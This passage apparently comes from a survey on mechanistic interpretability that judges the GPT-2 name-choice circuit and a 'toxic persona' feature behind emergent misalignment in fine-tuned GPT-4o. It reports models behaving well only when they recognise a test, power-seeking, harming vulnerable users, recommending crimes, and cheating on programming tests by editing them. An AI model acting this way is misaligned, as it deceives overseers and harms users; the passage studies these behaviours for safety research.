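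Adding a requirement of stability, meaning that the relationship should survive changes in background conditions, is not enough to exclude causes that explain very little. The requirement seems to count against the long list, which depends on more conditions than any one item in it. Seeing red leads to pecking only if there is enough light, and food may do so only if the pigeon can smell it. But we can write all these conditions into the cause, which then becomes "any of the complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck" and is perfectly stable but explains almost nothing.

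Franklin-Hall concludes that the account needs to limit which variables count. One option is to allow only properties that are natural in some metaphysical sense. John Campbell has proposed another, which is to prefer variables that people can control. Campbell's proposal is little help with neural networks, because researchers can overwrite any activation.

The architecture partly solves this problem, since a fixed list of heads, neurons and layers excludes most of the strange combinations. However, researchers who also consider directions have infinitely many candidates again. The list can also be too strict, because it leaves out either-or causes. In the OR network, the proportional cause of an output of 1 is that at least one of A and B is 1, which is a better explanation than either node alone.

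### Woodward's reply

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, agrees that the earlier definition of proportionality was inadequate and offers a new one, but rejects the argument that physics always explains more. Woodward holds that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, so it is not enough for a derivation to exist in principle. Richard Feynman had helped to create the theory that governs the behaviour of electrons, yet said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later showed what superconductivity depends on.

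This reply is weaker for neural networks, because a computer can display every step from the weights to the output, and Woodward allows that a displayed derivation counts even if no human can follow it. Researchers can also rerun the model with any change they like, which answers a defender of higher-level explanations who objects that one run shows only what the output is, not how it would change. So the weights still can't be dismissed as a merely theoretical explanation.

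Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* is more useful here. *Autonomy generalised* summarises it as the idea that some lower-level details matter at first but make no further difference once we take the higher-level facts into account. Researchers can test this by holding the strength of a head's signal fixed, replacing the rest of its output with values from other prompts, and measuring the logit difference. If the difference stays the same, the remaining details are irrelevant given the signal, and they have a better reason than convenience for leaving them out. If it changes, their description is too coarse.

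### A dozen explanatory virtues

Depth is only one of the things that make an explanation good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect a dozen *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They think such a list is needed partly because two groups gave incompatible explanations of the same model, and both seemed valid.

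They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations. These are simplicity, success on data that the explanation was not built to fit (*fruitfulness*), and being *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. Suppose an explanation of verb agreement fails on sentences with adverbs, and a researcher adds "except after an adverb". This makes the explanation more accurate but also more complex. If the score rises, the original explanation was easy to vary. If the score falls, the added complexity outweighed the gain in accuracy.

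Another virtue, *co-explanation*, measures how well an explanation connects several observations:

co-explanation = log( probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities )

For example, suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2, but implies that the model will show either both or neither. The probability of both is then 1/2, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the co-explanation is 1 bit. An explanation that treated the behaviours as independent would score 0.

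Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits highly for accuracy and falsifiability, but poorly for co-explanation, unifying different phenomena and appealing to general laws. Researchers usually find a circuit for one task and pay little attention to how it relates to other circuits. Compact proofs, the method Gross and colleagues used, do better overall, but nobody knows how to apply them usefully to much larger models.

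These ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and the two don't specify how much each virtue should count. Their emphasis on unification also seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward, who deny that covering more systems makes an explanation deeper. The conflict largely disappears within a single model. For example, Li and Subramani found components in one model that the circuits for all six of their tasks shared. An account of what these components do would explain something about all six behaviours and predict how changing one component affects each of them, so it would also be deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard.

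### Whether two models share an explanation

If several models work in the same way, researchers need to explain only one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without first finding out what it is. They start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method has three steps:

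1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact.
2. Check whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times and calculate the *congruity*. It is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens only half the time, so that similarity can't tell the two models apart.

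They first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sorted the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that counted duplicates.

On the Mary-and-John task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within GPT-2, but 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large.

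There are two reasons to be cautious about applying a smaller model's explanation to a larger one. First, models in the same family learned from the same data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Second, Gupta and colleagues found that removing the name-retrieving heads lowered the score in Pythia-2.8B but not in the 410M model. Two models can therefore both detect the repeated name and copy the other one, yet respond differently when heads are removed. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so a researcher has to decide how deep the explanation must go before borrowing it.

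### Success on a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would decide how deep an explanation has to go by asking what researchers want to do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues recommend judging interpretability research by its results on a *proxy task*, a measurable task that tracks progress towards a more important goal.

Their leading example is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

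The team contrasts this with its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, which measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It was unclear what a smaller reconstruction error meant for anything else. The team learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly false.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the task. A model could contain several structures that each solve the proxy task, only one of which helps with the real goal. Researchers have to rule out the others, which is the identifiability problem again. Joshi and colleagues think the probes failed because the training data did not determine which features would generalise.

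Nanda and colleagues already accept part of this criticism. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to test their methods on different data, and they accept a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether researchers should work out in advance when a method will fail or find out by trying it.

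Trying a method on a model is a reasonable way to audit one that already exists. But the larger purpose of the Sonnet audit was to learn how to evaluate future models, which nobody can test yet. The best available evidence is how well the explanation holds up under new prompts, larger interventions and further training of current models. Success on one proxy task is therefore not a substitute for a deeper explanation when researchers want to extrapolate to future models.

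### Why training produced the component

Even a deep explanation of how a head works doesn't explain why the model has that head. The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. By this standard, we explain a plant's height more fully if we also say why the plant got so much water, perhaps because the summer was rainy. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that adding earlier causes improves an explanation, but they distinguish this from showing in more detail how height varies with water. Knowing that the summer was rainy would not help a gardener predict the effect of more fertiliser.

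A component explains the output given the model's weights, and training explains the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about researchers who only collect components. They compare listing all of a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They hope developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, will supply some of the general principles that circuit research lacks.

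A component can explain how a fully trained model does something without explaining why the model first learned to do it. In Pythia-1B, one head carries the signal for verb agreement at the end of training. But the model could already make verbs agree early in training, when it relied on two other heads, so the head it uses at the end can't be why it first learned agreement.

Researchers can find out what training contributes by changing the training data and retraining the model. For the Mary-and-John task, they might remove most passages that repeat a name. They would need to train several models on each version of the data, because components can also differ by chance. If the new models lose both the name-copying heads and the behaviour, the repeated names help to explain both. If the new models still choose the right name using other components, the repeated names explain which mechanism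 the original model learned, but not why it learned the behaviour.

This would take a lot of resources with a large model, and it isn't always necessary. A developer who wants to know what will happen if they disable a head can ignore its history, because the current weights and the prompt determine the result. The history matters if they want to know whether the next model will behave the same way, because that model will have different weights and may not have the head at all.

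## Two published claims judged by every test

In 2022 Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads explain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John". In 2025 a team at OpenAI claimed that one feature controls whether GPT-4o becomes malicious in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The second claim covers a wider range of behaviour but attributes it to a single component.

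Researchers have re-examined both claims often enough for us to judge each on six points: whether the component is necessary, sufficient, specific and unique, whether the behaviour can be deduced from it, and how deep the explanation goes. Lan and colleagues point out that the field has no widely accepted system for auditing such claims, so someone with stricter thresholds could judge the same evidence more harshly.

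### What the 26 heads do

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using *path patching*, which replaces only what a head sends along chosen connections. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. They began with the heads that directly affect the final logits, then looked for the heads that those depend on, and so on back to the early layers. The heads process "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in this order:

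1. *Previous-token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John". *Induction heads* attend to "went", where the previous-token heads left their information. Both kinds write a signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on, which makes later heads attend less to "John".
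4. Three *name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two *negative name movers* do the reverse of step 4 and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when it is wrong. The last eight heads are backups for the name movers.

Of these labels, "name mover" has the best evidence. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

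They also found that the signal in step 2 mainly carries where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their output on sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different place. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

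### Removing the heads, and removing everything else

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In a later experiment by Gong and colleagues, it fell by 11%. Wang and colleagues then ranked the other heads by their direct effect on the logits after the ablation and called the top eight "backups".

These eight heads do different things in an ordinary run. Four behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly copies the first "John", and another seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes only what they do after the damage.

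So the name movers are not necessary by the ordinary test, even as a group. The evidence that the S-inhibition heads are necessary is stronger. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output these four heads send to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and the logit difference dropped sharply. But the circuit as a whole failed Shi and colleagues' independence test, so some of the relevant computation must happen outside the 26 heads.

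The main evidence for sufficiency is the circuit's faithfulness of 87%, although Miller and colleagues showed how much that figure depends on the method. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP running when they isolated the circuit. Ablating any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues left to future work.

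The circuit is also far from complete, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the targeted search. The sets of heads that revealed this gap usually mixed several groups and had no obvious interpretation, so they don't show what the account is missing. In the minimality test, every head made a difference of at least 1%, so all 26 contribute something, but 1% is a low threshold.

### Other prompts, other tasks and other circuits

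All these scores come from sentences built on 15 templates. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences even within that set, and other researchers have since found that the order of the two names affects how well a circuit performs. None of the re-examinations described here isolated the original 26 heads on sentences people wrote for other purposes, so we don't know how far these results hold beyond the templates.

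The model's own success rate also depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on this task, measured an accuracy of 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The prompts may differ, and so may the scoring, since Wang and colleagues' measure counts a success even when the model ranks a word like "the" above both names. If the scoring accounts for the gap, the circuit can't explain most of the failures, because it was never meant to explain why the model outputs a name at all.

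Wang and colleagues also did not ablate the circuit and measure performance on unrelated tasks, which would have tested whether the circuit is specific. Their other experiments suggest it is not. On sequences of random tokens, the duplicate-token heads still attended to earlier copies of a token, and the induction heads still continued repeated sequences. These heads seem to detect repetition of any kind, and choosing between two names is one use of it.

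Li and Subramani reached a similar conclusion about the same task in five newer models, where ablating another task's heads and MLP blocks often hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. That result may not hold for GPT-2 small, whose circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand and without including MLPs. The heads may also be general while the connections between them are specific. Testing this would require cutting only the connections the circuit uses and checking whether the model can still perform other tasks.

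The list of heads is not unique, since the simpler circuit without backups and Chen and colleagues' two nearly separate circuits also produce the right name. The algorithm might still be unique if all these circuits carry out the same steps. Chen and colleagues' three-connection circuit probably uses a different algorithm, but it may show only what GPT-2 can do when most of it is disabled.

### When both names repeat

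Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step procedure: find all the names so far, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. Someone can use this description to deduce an answer for a new sentence, including one that doesn't fit the templates. For example, if both names occur twice, the procedure removes both and has nothing left to output.

They tested this by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. As a control, they added a sentence that repeats "John" instead.

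| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was right about the direction. Repeating "Mary" made the model prefer the right name less often, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. But the procedure can't explain why the model still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time. In these passages, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original sentences, and Wang and colleagues did not work out the consequences. They also admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. The test therefore shows that the description supports predictions about new inputs, but it is weak evidence that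 people needed the circuit to make those predictions.

The explanation is fairly deep where it covers the position signal. A researcher who knows that the early heads pass on a position can answer the kind of what-if question that Hitchcock and Woodward use to measure depth. If the name were different, very little would change. If it had first occurred elsewhere, the later heads would avoid the wrong place. Other parts of the explanation are shallower. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not examine how the duplicate-token heads' weights detect a repeat.

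It is also unclear how much of the explanation carries over to larger models. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits, but some of these did not attend to the two names. Sun and Toneva later found that activations in the GPT-2 models are similar enough to suggest a shared explanation. Both findings can be true if the models use the same general method but differ in its last step.

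### Bad advice and malicious answers

The second claim concerns *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing code with security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

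Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) set out to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. (This is Miles Wang of OpenAI, not Kevin Wang, who led the work on GPT-2.) They first showed that the training data need not be flawed code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Models fine-tuned on the wrong answers became misaligned, while those fine-tuned on the correct ones did not. When GPT-4o had been trained on bad car maintenance advice and was asked for quick ways to make money, it answered "Rob a bank".

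The score is the share of answers to 44 open-ended prompts that another model judged to show an intent to harm or control people, or to promote illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, the insecure-code model 20%, and models trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars between 56% and 71%. Subtly wrong advice raised the score slightly more on average than obviously wrong advice.

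Wang and colleagues suspected that "writes insecure code" and "wants to rule the world", two traits that seem unrelated, were related inside the model.

### From two million features to one

To find the connection, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, which is GPT-4o before its training as a chatbot. They then narrowed down the features:

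1. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after each of nine bad fine-tunings, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength.
3. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
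4. They studied the ten that worked best by reading the texts that activate them most.

The strongest feature had the tenth-largest increase in activation. In the base model's training data, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and in chats on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

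Unlike "toxic", the word "persona" implies that the feature represents a character with many traits. The best evidence for this is that the feature activates more on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character than on other jailbreaks. Across pairs with one jailbreak of each kind, its peak activation is higher on the character jailbreak 93% of the time. But prompts that describe a character in detail may also be longer, and a longer prompt gives the feature more chances to reach a high peak.

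The same 44 prompts were used to choose the feature and to measure its effect, which usually inflates the measured effect. Here the effect is too large for that to matter much, and it also appeared in many separately fine-tuned models.

### Raising and lowering the feature

The table compares the original GPT-4o with the same model when Wang and colleagues raised the toxic persona feature, and with the fine-tuned models. The bad-advice column covers eight models, trained on obviously or subtly wrong advice in four subjects.

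| Behaviour | GPT-4o | Feature raised | Bad advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 56–71% | 20% |
| Power-seeking | 0% | 68% | 59–79% | 33% |
| Illegal recommendations | 0% | 54% | 83–96% | 14% |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1% | 34% | 85–92% | 22% |
| Vulnerable code | 8% | 36% | 53–84% | 32% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 0% | 61–92% | 12% |
| Pretending to use tools | 12% | 6% | 57–81% | 5% |

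Raising one feature in a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data was enough to produce about as much misalignment overall as fine-tuning on bad advice did. This result comes from steering, which shows only what a feature *can* do. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" and acknowledges that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

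A smaller rise in the feature's activity, of the kind that training produces, isn't always enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that cheat on programming tests, for example by editing the test. The feature became more active than in a comparison model, but misalignment on the main score stayed at 0%. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misalignment appeared only at higher proportions (25% was enough for health advice and 75% for code). Wang and colleagues treat the early rise as a possible warning sign, and it may well be useful as one.

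To test necessity, Wang and colleagues subtracted the feature's direction from the activations of the misaligned models. Misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so something else must have contributed to the legal model's behaviour. Subtraction also differs from ablation because it can push the feature below its normal level. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues that did ablate a misalignment direction, found by comparing average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

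There is also a type of bad answer that doesn't involve the feature. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, including harmless ones, some models became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned within 5 to 10 training steps. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. They conclude that this is probably a different phenomenon, partly because the harmless datasets had nearly the same effect as the bad ones. That is a sensible reason to separate the two phenomena, but excluding a case because the feature is inactive would make the feature necessary by definition.

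### A second persona, and a stronger feature

The search had covered only features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at those that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most responds to explanatory and instructional writing, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Raising this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

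This complicates the account, because researchers can remove the behaviour without intervening on the toxic persona feature. Lowering the features that protect against misalignment usually did little to make the original model misbehave, while raising the toxic persona feature did a lot. In Mackie's terms, a raised toxic persona looks like part of a condition that produces misalignment, and a weakened assistant persona may be another part.

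The toxic persona may not be the strongest candidate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, selected features by a different method. They took a misaligned model, collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and estimated how much mean-ablating each feature would change the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. This method favours features that contributed to the answer over features that only became more active.

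The top feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing called "provocative", responds to angry political argument. When they raised it in an aligned model, misalignment rose by 53 percentage points, more than with any other feature they tried. The same feature also caused the largest rise, 40 points, in a model endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't, so it isn't specific to emergent misalignment. They don't name the models they used, so we can't compare the feature's strength directly with that of the toxic persona. But their result does show that which feature ranks highest depends on how researchers choose the candidates.

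Evidence from outside OpenAI mostly supports the general picture. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Raising single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering could return misaligned models to nearly their original rates. This nearly replicates both OpenAI findings, but it again involves several features rather than one.

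### Explanations without a persona

Raising and lowering a feature can't show why training on bad code strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a persona explanation, but also describes two alternative explanations that don't require a persona.

The first explanation, by Minegishi and colleagues, is spillover. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions lie close together, especially if the properties they represent often occurred together in the training data. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens the features close to it. On this view, the toxic persona feature rises because it is close to whatever feature represents insecure code.

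Wang and colleagues have some evidence that spillover is not the full explanation. When they raised the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave higher probability to the training sets' wrong answers and lower probability to nearly all the sets of correct answers. Training on wrong answers would therefore strengthen this feature even if it had no neighbours, because strengthening it directly improves the model's predictions. Spillover could still add to the effect.

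The other rival explanation, by Wyse and colleagues, is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to follow cues in the prompt and to perceive hostile intent. In their experiments, the misaligned model's behaviour changed with the wording of the prompt, while that of the base model and a model trained on secure code changed little. This explanation seems partly compatible with a persona, because a model might adopt a villainous persona more readily when a prompt hints at one. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to measure the persona features while varying the hints.

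*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The assistant might then behave badly because its character has broken down, not because another character has replaced it. The paper suggests a good test for future work, which is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as a range of personas the way the original model did. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed intact, the change would not depend on a general collapse.

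### One feature behind many traits

The toxic persona feature is a better candidate than any single-task circuit for a super-explanatory property, meaning one property that explains many others. Raising it makes GPT-4o seek power, recommend crimes, write unsafe code and harm vulnerable users. These traits appear together after training on bad advice about cars, which would be odd without some common cause.

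The obvious objection, shown in the last two rows of the table above, is that models trained on bad advice make factual errors and pretend to have used tools, but raising the feature causes neither. Wang and colleagues report that no single feature produced the same pattern of behaviour as any fine-tuned model.

A defender could reply that the factual errors don't need a persona, since the training data consisted of wrong answers. Results from the insecure-code model support this reply. Nobody trained it to get facts wrong, and it made factual errors only 12% of the time and pretended to use tools only 5%. Most of its other traits are ones that the toxic persona feature produces, and it is the model in which lowering the feature worked best. So the feature may come close to being super-explanatory for the misalignment that insecure code causes.

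For bad advice, a small group of features is a better explanation than the toxic persona alone. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice a feature for understatement. Raising one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors in 22% of answers and made the model pretend to use tools in 33%, which accounts for part of what the toxic persona leaves unexplained. If different datasets produce misalignment through different mixtures of features, "emergent misalignment" covers related but different mechanisms, somewhat as "jade" covers two different minerals.

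Stories in the training data may explain why several developers' models have such features. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for those most closely connected to the features they had identified, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. If those stories are the source, then a shared history of learning from human writing unites misaligned models, much as common descent unites tigers, and the feature is how that history shows up in one model. But finding documents that match a feature doesn't show that the model learned the feature from them.

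The feature can't be the whole essence of the behaviour. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on a small number of correct health answers reduced its misalignment to 0.5%, even though the toxic persona feature became only partly less active and stayed above its original level.

### The two verdicts

| Test | 26 heads in GPT-2 small | Toxic persona feature in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Partly. Ablating all three name movers costs 5% of the score, but the S-inhibition heads matter more | Nearly, after insecure code. Less so after bad legal advice |
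| Sufficient | Mostly, by the original method: 87% of the score, with every MLP still running | Yes, when steered strongly: 57% misalignment. Smaller natural rises are not always enough |
| Specific | Probably not, since several heads also respond to repetition in random text | Unclear. It causes some bad behaviours and not others, but its effect on ordinary abilities is mostly unknown |
| Unique | No. Very different circuits also choose the right name | No. Other features also cause or prevent misalignment |
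| Deducible | Which name the model should prefer, but not how strongly or when it will fail | That bad behaviour will spread, but not which traits or how much |
| Deep | Fairly deep about the position signal, shallow about the MLPs and some attention patterns | Moderately. It helps to explain why training spreads bad behaviour, but rival accounts remain |

The circuit explanation is more detailed, because we know what the circuit's parts send to one another. The persona feature explains a broader range of behaviour and matters more to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Neither claim passes every test, but both are well supported if we read them as "this component makes a large contribution to the behaviour".

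Several of the missing tests would be straightforward. None of the studies described here measured how much ablating the 26 heads in GPT-2 small harms unrelated tasks, or tested those heads in isolation on ordinary text. For the persona feature, the main check for side effects was that answers stayed coherent. Researchers could test whether lowering the feature also makes a model worse at writing convincing villains or recognising abuse, which would matter to a developer who wanted to suppress the feature permanently.

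Researchers could also raise several features together, in the proportions a bad dataset produces, and compare the result with the fine-tuned model trait by trait. If the patterns matched, a group of features would explain what no single feature has. The hardest missing test is to train models with and without stories about villains, then fine-tune both on insecure code. If only the models trained on the stories became malicious, that would be good evidence that the explanation starts in the training data.
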